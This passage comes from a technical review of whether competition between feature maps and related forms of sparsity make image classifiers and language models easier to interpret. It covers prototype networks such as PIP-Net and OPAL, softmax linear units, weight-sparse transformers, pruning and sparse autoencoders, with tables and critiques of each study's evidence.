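|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.93 |
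| PIP-Net, before training with labels | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.60 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet-50 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, before training with labels | ResNet-50 | 0.29 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.46 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.36 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.14 |

The last four are earlier prototype networks, starting with ProtoPNet in 2019. The fairest comparison is between networks with a ResNet backbone, where PIP-Net has a purity of 0.65 and ProtoPNet 0.46. Changing PIP-Net's backbone makes a bigger difference. All four versions of PIP-Net use the same softmax, but their purity ranges from 0.29 to 0.93, so competition isn't enough to produce pure prototypes. It remains unknown whether competition is necessary, because the comparison doesn't include a version of PIP-Net without it.

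In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) trained PIP-Net on top of a frozen general-purpose vision model and found a much lower purity of 47.0% on CUB. The different backbone probably explains much of the drop, and they also had to adapt the measure, but the result suggests that 0.93 is not typical of the method.

A confusing prototype can also have high purity. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, show a PIP-Net prototype that mixes throats and heads of different colours. A prototype for crowns of any colour could score perfectly on purity and still leave a reader unsure what it had found. A prototype that is easy to understand can also have low purity, such as the one for "anything bright blue" that Nauta and colleagues mention, which has no fixed body part.

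Michalski and colleagues use the competition to repair mixed prototypes. A user sorts some of a prototype's patches into two kinds, and the method duplicates the map and trains each copy on one kind. Since both copies are in the same softmax, raising one copy's share of a patch tends to lower the other's, which helps separate them. They tested this with human participants on images of birds, cars and pets, and report more consistent prototypes with no loss of accuracy.

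### Five maps for every class

Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, kept PIP-Net's softmax and its single best location per map, but removed the learned class weights. Each class has five maps of its own from the start, so a network for 200 bird species has 1,000. It works as follows:

1. A layer of 1 by 1 filters combines the backbone's maps into five maps per class.
2. A softmax across all these maps gives each one a share of each location.
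3. For each map, the network keeps the largest share and remembers its location.
4. It divides the resulting list of numbers by its length (the square root of the sum of their squares).
5. It compares this list with a fixed direction for each class, which has equal positive entries for the class's own maps and zeros for all others. The class score is minus the distance between the two.

Here is a small version with two classes, two maps per class and three locations:

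| Map | Left | Middle | Right | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Cat 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Dog 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Dog 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The four largest shares form a vector of length 1.02, and dividing each share by that length gives 0.68, 0.59, 0.20 and 0.39. The direction for "cat" is 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 and the direction for "dog" is 0, 0, 0.71, 0.71. The scaled vector is 0.45 from the "cat" direction and 1.08 from the "dog" direction, so the network outputs "cat".

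There is an easier way to read this decision. If $s_k$ is the largest share of map $k$, and each class has $m$ maps, the squared distance to class $c$ is

$$\lVert z - a_c \rVert^2 = 2 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{m}\,\lVert s \rVert} \sum_{k \in c} s_k$$

where $z$ is the rescaled list, $a_c$ the direction and $\lVert s \rVert$ the length of the original list. Only the sum differs between classes, so the network always picks the class whose maps have the largest total. In the example, that is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 for "cat" against 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 for "dog". With five maps per class, ten numbers from at most ten locations are enough to explain why one bird species beat another.

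OPAL's competition is soft. Its softmax can give several maps a share of the same location, as at the right-hand location above, where two maps have shares of 0.3 and 0.4. OPAL also lacks PIP-Net's training term for a single winner. Carretero and colleagues nevertheless call the competition "winner-takes-all" and write that one location can't support several maps at once.

OPAL also differs in that every map belongs to a class, so it has no spare maps for the background. The shares from a patch of sky must either be spread thinly or count slightly towards some species. When Carretero and colleagues used ten maps per class instead of five, a few maps did come to represent background.

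### What does the competition contribute?

The OPAL experiments come closer than most to isolating competition, because Carretero and colleagues switched OPAL's parts on and off separately. All versions in the table use ConvNeXt-Tiny, and each figure is an average of three runs. Versions that don't take each map's maximum take its average over all locations.

| Version | Birds (CUB) | Cars | Pets |
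|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.2% | 87.8% | 91.0% |
| Ordinary network with softmax competition | 57.4% | 48.9% | 88.1% |
| Fixed directions, average | 85.0% | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| Fixed directions, average, competition | 84.0% | 90.4% | 93.4% |
| Fixed directions, maximum | 82.0% | 85.5% | 93.2% |
| Fixed directions, maximum, competition (OPAL) | 85.6% | 90.3% | 92.8% |

Adding competition to an ordinary network lowers its accuracy on birds by 27 points, probably because the classifier has to learn from very small numbers. With 768 maps sharing a total of 1 at each location, the average share is 0.0013, and the classifier had only 30 epochs to learn. PIP-Net shows that a network with a softmax over its maps can reach 84% on the same birds with suitable training.

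With fixed directions, the effect of competition depends on how the network summarises each map. When the network takes the maximum, competition raises accuracy by 3.6 points on birds and 4.8 on cars but lowers it by 0.4 on pets. When it takes the average, competition lowers accuracy by 1.0 point on birds and 0.2 on cars but raises it by 0.8 on pets. So competition mostly makes up for the accuracy lost by keeping one location per map, which is useful because keeping a single location makes the explanation short.

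OPAL as a whole matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of 45 combinations of backbone and dataset. On ImageNet it was slightly less accurate, at 76.1% compared with 76.7%.

The effect on redundancy is much larger. For each test image, Carretero and colleagues counted the distinct locations at which the five maps of the correct class had their maximum. Their redundancy score is 0% if all five maxima are at different locations, 75% if there are two distinct locations, and 100% if all five are at the same one.

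| Dataset | Redundancy without competition | Redundancy with competition |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 77.3% | 1.7% |
| Cars | 78.7% | 1.4% |
| Pets | 93.2% | 1.0% |
| Dogs | 93.6% | 4.9% |
| Flowers | 72.1% | 0.1% |

Only the softmax differs between the two columns, so the effect here comes from competition. The fixed direction for a class rewards five equal values, and without competition the simplest way to get them is for all five maps to detect the same thing. With competition, five identical maps would each get at most a fifth of the softmax weight at the location they share, so they can reach higher values by responding at different locations.

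This result is less informative than it looks. The maps peak in different places partly because the softmax stops two maps from both having a large share of one location, and those places needn't be meaningful parts. The low scores show that an OPAL explanation doesn't point to the same spot five times, but a random explanation would score low too. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose last layer has 7 by 7 locations, five peaks placed at random would score about 5%.

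Two other measures use the labelled bird parts in CUB. Consistency is higher when a prototype falls on the same part in different images of its class, and stability is higher when it stays on that part despite random noise added to the image.

| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
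| OPAL with neither competition nor maximum | 40.3 | 65.1 |

OPAL is about ten points better on both measures than the version without competition or the maximum. That version has almost the same accuracy (85.0%). But Carretero and colleagues removed competition and the maximum together, so the gain could come from either. LucidPPN has the highest consistency, but it was helped by a separate network that finds object parts.

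PIP-Net has a purity of 0.93 on these birds, but a consistency of only 49.8. The two numbers can't be compared directly because the measures differ in several ways. Still, purity depends only on the strongest examples, a weakness it shares with the automatic labels in DISCOVER.

### A score that splits into exact pieces

In Supervised Hebbian Class Networks, Loverich gives every map in every layer a class, and maps compete only with others of the same class. In the network for CIFAR-10, each class has 128 maps per layer and keeps the eight strongest at each location. The class score comes straight from these winners, with no learned weights:

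$$S_k = \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{P_\ell K_\ell} \sum_{p} \sum_{j} h_{\ell,p,j}^2$$

Here $h_{\ell,p,j}$ is the value of map $j$ of class $k$ at location $p$ in layer $\ell$, after the competition. $P_\ell$ is the number of locations in the layer, and $K_\ell$ is the number of winners per class at each location. The score for each layer is the average of the squared winning values.

Suppose a layer has two locations and keeps two winners per class. If the winners for "cat" have the values 3 and −1 at the first location and 2 and 1 at the second, the layer adds the mean of their squares, (9 + 1 + 4 + 1) / 4 = 3.75, to the score. The 3 contributes 2.25 of this, or 60%. The whole score can be split exactly in the same way by layer, location and map.

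Squaring removes the sign, so −3 would count as much as 3. A filter that gives a positive value to edges that are bright on the right also gives a negative value to edges that are bright on the left, and both add to its class's score. No map can count against its own class. Each class also has eight winners at every location whatever the image shows, so telling which class is more likely requires the sizes of the winners' values, not just a list of winners.

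A similar network with fully connected layers averaged 98.1% on handwritten digits. Loverich makes no claim that either network is easier to interpret.

Loverich also measured how accurate the CIFAR-10 network would be if only one layer counted towards the score. The filter sizes determine how much of the 32 by 32 image can affect one location:

| Layer | Locations | Pixels that can affect one location | Winning values per class | Accuracy from this layer's score |
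|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 × 30 | 3 × 3 | 7,200 | 11.2% |
| 2 | 13 × 13 | up to 10 × 10 | 1,352 | 32.6% |
| 3 | 2 × 2 | 29 × 29 to 31 × 31 | 32 | 72.0% |
| All | | | 8,584 | 80.7% |

The first layer's contributions come from precise places in the image, but used alone they classify hardly better than guessing among ten classes. The third layer's contributions are few and much more accurate, but each depends on more than 80% of the image. Tracing one of them to the top left, for example, therefore explains very little, even though this layer matters most. Leaving out the other two layers would also misrepresent the decision, since they raise accuracy by almost nine points.

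### How much of the image does a location cover?

PIP-Net and OPAL have the same problem, though less visibly. Both illustrate an explanation with small image patches, which OPAL finds by scaling the position of the winning location up to the size of the image. Carretero and colleagues call such a patch "the exact evidence" for a map's contribution. But the number at that location comes from many layers of filters, and each layer widens the area of the image that the number depends on. The last stage of ConvNeXt-Tiny applies three 7 by 7 filters in a row to a grid of 7 by 7 locations, so every location can depend on the whole image.

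*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* argues that ProtoPNet and the networks derived from it localise to the entire image rather than to object parts, and that their visualisations are misleading. To fix this, it restricts the architecture so that each location depends on a limited area of the image.

A map can depend on the whole image, but nearby pixels usually affect it most. One could check this by covering everything outside the patch and seeing whether the map's share stays high. Carretero and colleagues don't report such a test. In a competing network, the test should also measure the rival maps, because covering the background could change a map's share by weakening or strengthening them.

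Even a perfectly accurate patch would show only where a map responded. Finding out why it responded there means tracing the value back through the backbone, an ordinary network without competing groups, with all the difficulties of tracing through earlier layers. A map might respond to a beak because of its shape, its colour or a shadow below it, and the exact sum at the end of the network would be the same in each case.

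### Do people recognise the prototypes?

In the most useful recent test, Pardyl and colleagues showed 120 people the patches that best represent one prototype, then a new image with four marked regions, and asked which region matched the prototype. The right answer was the region the network had assigned to that prototype. People could also answer "none of the above", so guessing would succeed at most 25% of the time.

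| Method | All images | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | 51.5% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% |
| PIP-Net | 60.1% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| DisParQ | 69.1% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% |

PartImageNet is a more varied set of objects with labelled parts. People clearly learned something from PIP-Net's prototypes, but they still chose the wrong answer four times in ten. They were asked only about prototypes that were among the four most important for some image, the ones a reader of an explanation would see.

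The order of the three methods fits the idea that competition helps. DisParQ gives each location to exactly one concept, PIP-Net pushes its softmax towards a single winner, and CFM lets concepts overlap. But the methods also learn their concepts differently, and CFM uses a different backbone, so we can't tell from this study whether competition explains the order. On birds, where PIP-Net's purity was first measured, DisParQ and PIP-Net did not differ significantly.

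The participants also rated how consistently each prototype showed the same thing. They rated DisParQ higher than PIP-Net overall, but gave all three methods similarly low ratings on PartImageNet. People still matched DisParQ's prototypes to the right region 69% of the time on that dataset, so they can evidently use prototypes they find inconsistent.

Other recent studies involve different kinds of prototype networks. In a user study in *Tell me why* (2025), an average of 86% of the 50 examples examined for each prototype fitted a single category. *ProDG* (2026) reports that, on ImageNet, people could tell explanations based on a network's most likely classes from those based on random classes significantly better than chance. In one of two studies in *EPIC* (2025), people shown explanations for the two highest-scoring classes could tell them apart better than chance.

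The other *EPIC* study examined whether an explanation helps people judge if the network is right. Participants tended to trust the network's correct predictions, but so would people who trusted every prediction, so the important result is how often participants rejected the wrong ones. A short list of plausible parts could easily make a mistake more convincing, since a network that confuses two species of sparrow may still highlight a real beak and a real wing.

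*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a position paper on prototypes for tabular data, describes the same weakness across the field. It argues that studies too often measure users' satisfaction instead of their task performance, and that the claimed benefits for human thinking remain largely unproven in practice. *Tell me why* also acknowledges that its study rated prototypes on their own, not as explanations of particular predictions.

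To test the effect of competition, an experiment could compare OPAL with and without its softmax. Both versions already exist, and their accuracy on pets differs by only 0.4 points. People would see the five patches behind each prediction and judge whether the prediction was correct. The patches would mostly repeat one spot without competition and cover several with it, so the experiment would test whether the extra variety helps people catch mistakes or only gives them more to look at.

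## Has competition or sparsity helped interpretation in other designs?

Few experiments compare competing feature maps with an ordinary network, but researchers have tested related ideas more thoroughly in other designs, mostly language models and small image classifiers. How far those results apply to feature maps depends on what competes in each design and whether the competition caused the benefit.

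### Soft competition in language models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested whether soft competition makes the neurons of a language model easier to understand. Working at the AI company Anthropic, they trained transformers with a new activation function in the layers that process each piece of text separately:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \text{softmax}(x)_i$$

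ExplaiNet uses the same softmax shares but adds each original value back, so the losing feature maps keep what they had. The design in this report shrinks them instead, turning the values 5, 4, 3, 1, −1 and −2 into 3.28, 0.96, 0.27, 0.01 and two numbers very close to zero.

On its own, this function made the models perform like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. With a LayerNorm added after the function, they performed about as well as ordinary models at every size, up to 50 billion parameters. A LayerNorm subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides the result by their standard deviation.

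Three of the researchers then judged 60 neurons from each of ten models, five with the new function and five matching ordinary ones, without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they took a minute or two to read roughly 20 snippets of text on which it responded strongly. They called the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses.

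In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%, too large a difference to be chance. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, which could easily be chance with 60 neurons from each model. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no softmax scored about halfway between the two kinds, so competition may explain only part of the increase.

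### Features that drop out of sight

The LayerNorm that restored performance also complicates the result. The researchers judged each neuron by its value before the LayerNorm, but the next layer receives the values after it. Here are two inputs to a layer of four neurons, leaving out the LayerNorm's learned scaling:

| Stage | One strong neuron | Two weaker neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Before competition | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
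| After softmax competition | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37, 0, 0 |
| After LayerNorm | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

Someone reading the middle row would probably ignore the second input, because its values are a tenth as large as the first one's. After the LayerNorm, the two patterns are equally strong overall. A feature spread thinly over several neurons can therefore influence the model even if it looks negligible to anyone inspecting the neurons.

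Elhage and colleagues found signs that this happens. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". Among the neuron's weak responses, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but they concluded that the new function may make some features easier to interpret by hiding others.

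They later became more pessimistic about their measure too, because it relies on a neuron's strongest responses. They came to doubt that those responses are a good guide when a design specifically encourages them to be consistent, as competition between feature maps is meant to do.

Hard competition leaves fewer ways for a feature to stay hidden. Later rescaling cannot restore a map that has been set to zero, and batch normalisation in a trained ResNet applies the same transformation to every image, so a weak pattern stays weak. A feature could still survive by sharing a map with a stronger one, which would make that map polysemantic.

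The gain may also be smaller for an image classifier, since Elhage and colleagues consider polysemantic neurons especially common in language models.

### Inhibition between neighbouring locations

Cohen and Gilmore's *ConwayNet* adds a rule to each layer of a convolutional network, but its units don't compete with rival maps. The rule, which training can't change, is modelled on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their eight neighbours are alive. It averages the layer's input over the eight surrounding locations. It raises the output of an inactive unit when about five eighths of the surroundings are active, and preserves the output of an active unit when the share is about three eighths.

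In a small convolutional network, saliency per pixel was 4 to 14 times higher on the object than off it, depending on the dataset. For the ordinary network the ratio ranged from 0.7 to 5. As in their fully connected networks, part of this is sensitivity built into the rule, which reacts most strongly near the edges of a pen stroke. Cohen and Gilmore therefore also tested what the network relied on, by replacing parts of handwritten digits with noise:

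| | With inhibition | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy with noise on the digit | 60.5% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy with noise on as many background pixels | 96.3% | 67.0% |
| Saliency on the digit relative to off it | 13 times | 3 times |
| The same ratio before training | 8 times | 12 times |

The noise test is good evidence that the network with inhibition relies on the digit and largely ignores the background, whereas the ordinary network depends on both. Saliency alone would have been weak evidence. The last row shows that saliency was already higher on the digits before training, when the networks had learned nothing about them, and that the ordinary network had the higher ratio at that point.

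Further controls suggest that inhibition in general isn't responsible for the advantage. Cohen and Gilmore replaced their rule with a published filter that excites near neighbours and inhibits more distant ones, as in the brain. Saliency was then only 1.1 times higher on the digit. Blurring each layer's input or output gave ratios of about 2 to 3. The advantage also disappeared when they put a learned convolution before the first layer with the rule. It was weak in a larger residual network, which begins with such a convolution.

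If another form of inhibition between locations doesn't reproduce the effect, there is little reason to expect competition between maps at a single location to do so. The experiments are more useful as an example of how to check an explanation, because they combine a matched network, five training runs, an intervention and several alternative rules.

### When a whole block of units wins

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) describes the design closest to hard competition. It divides a fully connected layer of 512 units, placed on top of a small convolutional network, into four modules. For each image, the layer keeps the strongest module and silences the other three. A module's strength is the square root of the sum of its squared values, so a module with values 3 and 4 has a strength of 5 and beats one with values 4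 and 2, whose strength is about 4.5. Both the 3 and the 4 then pass to the next layer, whereas a DecisiveNet would keep only the 4.

(In most of their experiments the modules have soft borders, so units near a border belong partly to two modules and aren't silenced completely.)

They also added two terms to the training objective, neither of which uses the class labels. One rewards a clear winner for each image, and the other rewards using all modules equally often across images.

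On 100 ImageNet classes, the competing network reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. Knowing which module won gave 0.94 bits of information about the class, out of a possible 2. In the ordinary network, knowing which of four equal blocks was strongest gave only 0.05 bits. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. This matched comparison clearly favours the competing network, whereas DecisiveNets reported its win shares without one.

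But the added objective may explain most of this specialisation. When Rossigneux and Haroun trained a network with the same objective but kept all modules active, which module was strongest also came to depend on the class. The modules in this network could not work alone, though, and its accuracy fell when only the winner was kept at test time. DecisiveNets have no such objective, and the stochastic networks have a penalty that discourages clear winners, so neither can be expected to specialise as much.

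Rossigneux and Haroun then removed one module at a time. They assigned each class to the module that won most often for it, and compared the loss of accuracy on a module's own classes with the loss on all others. The figures are percentage points from one training run of each network:

| Layer | Network | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
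| Second | Competing modules | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Third | Ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Third | Competing modules | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

Removing a module from the second layer does more damage to its own classes than to others, and the difference is almost the same with and without competition. The competing network looks better if the damage is compared as a ratio, which is 2 with competition and 1.5 without. In the third layer, the competing network is better on both measures.

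The result is still less informative than it seems. Averaged over all 100 classes, the accuracy losses from removing each of the four modules in the second layer add up to about 57 points, close to the network's accuracy of 59.4%. This would be expected if removing a module ruined the answer for every image it had won. In that case, the loss on a class mostly measures how often the module wins for that class, which was already known. In the ordinary network, the four losses add up to 97 points, more than its accuracy, because each image depends on several blocks at once.

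The experiment therefore shows that decisions pass through the winning module, which the design more or less guarantees, but it doesn't show what the module detects. A module is also a coarse unit of explanation, because knowing that an image went to the module for dogs and similar classes still leaves about 128 units to trace.

The finding that transfers best to feature maps may be that competition hurts accuracy less in later layers. It lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in the first fully connected layer but not at all in the second or third. DecisiveNets showed a similar pattern when competition was strongest in their widest, latest layers.

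### Removing connections instead of activity

Competition limits how many values a layer passes on, but a network can also be made sparse by limiting its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code with most weights set to zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights, tightening this limit as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

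They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still do the task when every unit outside it was frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

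The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records which kind, and a later part of the model copies this information to the end of the string.

A circuit for nested lists allowed an even stronger test. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Few explanations of a network have predicted a new failure in this way, and no study of competing feature maps has tried to.

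This success is limited to small models and simple tasks, and the researchers chose the three circuits they examined in detail because these looked simple. Each circuit took about a day of work. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights and reports that many of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike those of ordinary models.

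These models also contain some competition. At each point, they keep only the quarter of values that are largest in absolute terms. Loverich also selected values by absolute size, and competition in groups of four keeps the same share. Gao and colleagues found that adding some of this sparsity to sparse weights helped, but with too much, models of a given ability needed larger circuits. Mild competition may therefore be a useful addition, but the small circuits come mainly from the sparse weights.

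One unit in the nested-list circuit has three distinct levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. A list of winners would treat at least two of these levels as the same.

### Do sparse weights make units easier to name?

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested whether sparsity helps interpretation in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They removed a fifth of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, retrained the network, and repeated the process. After each round they applied network dissection, counting a unit as interpretable if its strong responses overlapped enough with the image areas labelled as one concept.

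In three runs, removing weights left the number of interpretable units, out of 2,048 examined, about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained. With fewer weights than that, both the number and accuracy fell. Removing weights therefore didn't make the units any easier to interpret.

This doesn't contradict the results for language models. Frankle and Bau counted units with a recognisable meaning, while Gao and colleagues measured how many connections a task needs. Frankle and Bau also removed far fewer weights. And network dissection uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's values, so it would miss any improvement in what the unit does at lower values.

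Even so, a pruned network could be easier to trace. If a filter that reads 576 values kept 16.8% of its weights, it would have about 97 nonzero weights. If maps also competed in groups of two, at most half of the values the filter reads would be above zero, leaving roughly 48 terms to inspect. Explaining why a map won would take about 97 products instead of up to 576.

Nobody appears to have combined competition and sparsity in a convolutional network and tested the result. The figures assume that the remaining weights are spread evenly. A short list of terms is also useful only if each term means something.

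### More units to choose from

Top-k sparse autoencoders add competition after a network has been trained, without changing how the network runs. An autoencoder represents the network's internal values using many more features than there are values, but keeps only the k most active features. It is trained to reconstruct the original values from those k features.

It matters that a sparse autoencoder has more units than the layer it is applied to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual reasoning that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons, and that sparse autoencoders separate them again. If a layer with 512 maps represents 2,000 features, an autoencoder with 4,000 units can give each feature its own unit, and the competition then selects the few that apply to an image. Competition among the original 512 maps has to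 drop features or let several share a map.

Two of the other designs fit this explanation. The new activation function made language models perform considerably worse until the LayerNorm let thinly spread features through again. When Gao and colleagues widened their models but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the models became more capable and their circuits became smaller.

DecisiveNets kept the standard layer widths. Doubling the number of maps in each layer and making them compete in pairs would be worth trying. Each location could then have as many active maps as the ordinary layer has in total, but the features could be spread across twice as many maps.

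Results for vision models are hard to judge. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) trains top-k autoencoders on vision models and scores each unit by how similar its most strongly activating images are to one another. It adds two penalties to the top-k rule to make the units more interpretable, which suggests that competition alone doesn't make them interpretable enough. The score also depends on the strongest responses, a weakness that Elhage and colleagues came to see in their own measure.

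*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out a more basic problem, which is that researchers lack complex images with known right answers for testing whether a unit's feature corresponds to something visible. One dataset contains pairs of bird pictures that differ in a single attribute, though its makers designed it for a different kind of network. These pairs would suit competing feature maps well, because researchers could check whether changing only that attribute changes the winner.

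*Capability ≠ Interpretability* reviews a test of interpretability in which people see the images that activate a unit most and least, then decide which of two new images also activates it strongly. A study of nine vision models applied this test to 720 units and found that more capable models weren't necessarily more interpretable. For competing units, images on which a rival won could again serve as the contrast.

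### How the tests compare

No design met all the criteria for a fair test of competition:

| Design | What is limited | Matched ordinary network | People judged units | Intervention | Likely source of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax linear units | Activity, softly | Yes, at five sizes | Yes, blinded | No | Competition and LayerNorm |
| ConwayNet | Activity, by surroundings | Yes | No | Noise on parts of the image | One particular rule |
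| Sparse competitive modules | Activity, one block per image | Yes | No | Removing blocks | Added training objective |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Weights, and activity mildly | Yes, at equal performance | Three circuits, not blinded | Removing the circuit or everything else | Sparse weights and greater width |
| Pruned ResNet-50 | Weights | Yes, before pruning | No | No | No benefit found |
| Top-k sparse autoencoders | Activity, after training | Not needed, as the network is unchanged | In some studies of vision models | Varies | Larger set of features |

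The one study with blinded judges included no intervention. The judges saw neurons that seemed to have a single meaning, but the rest of the model may have been using the same neurons for other things. Setting a neuron's weak responses to zero and measuring the effect on the model's predictions would have shown how much those hidden uses mattered. Researchers could run the same experiment on a competing feature map by removing only its narrow or weak wins, keeping the strong wins used to name it, and checking whether the model's decisions change.
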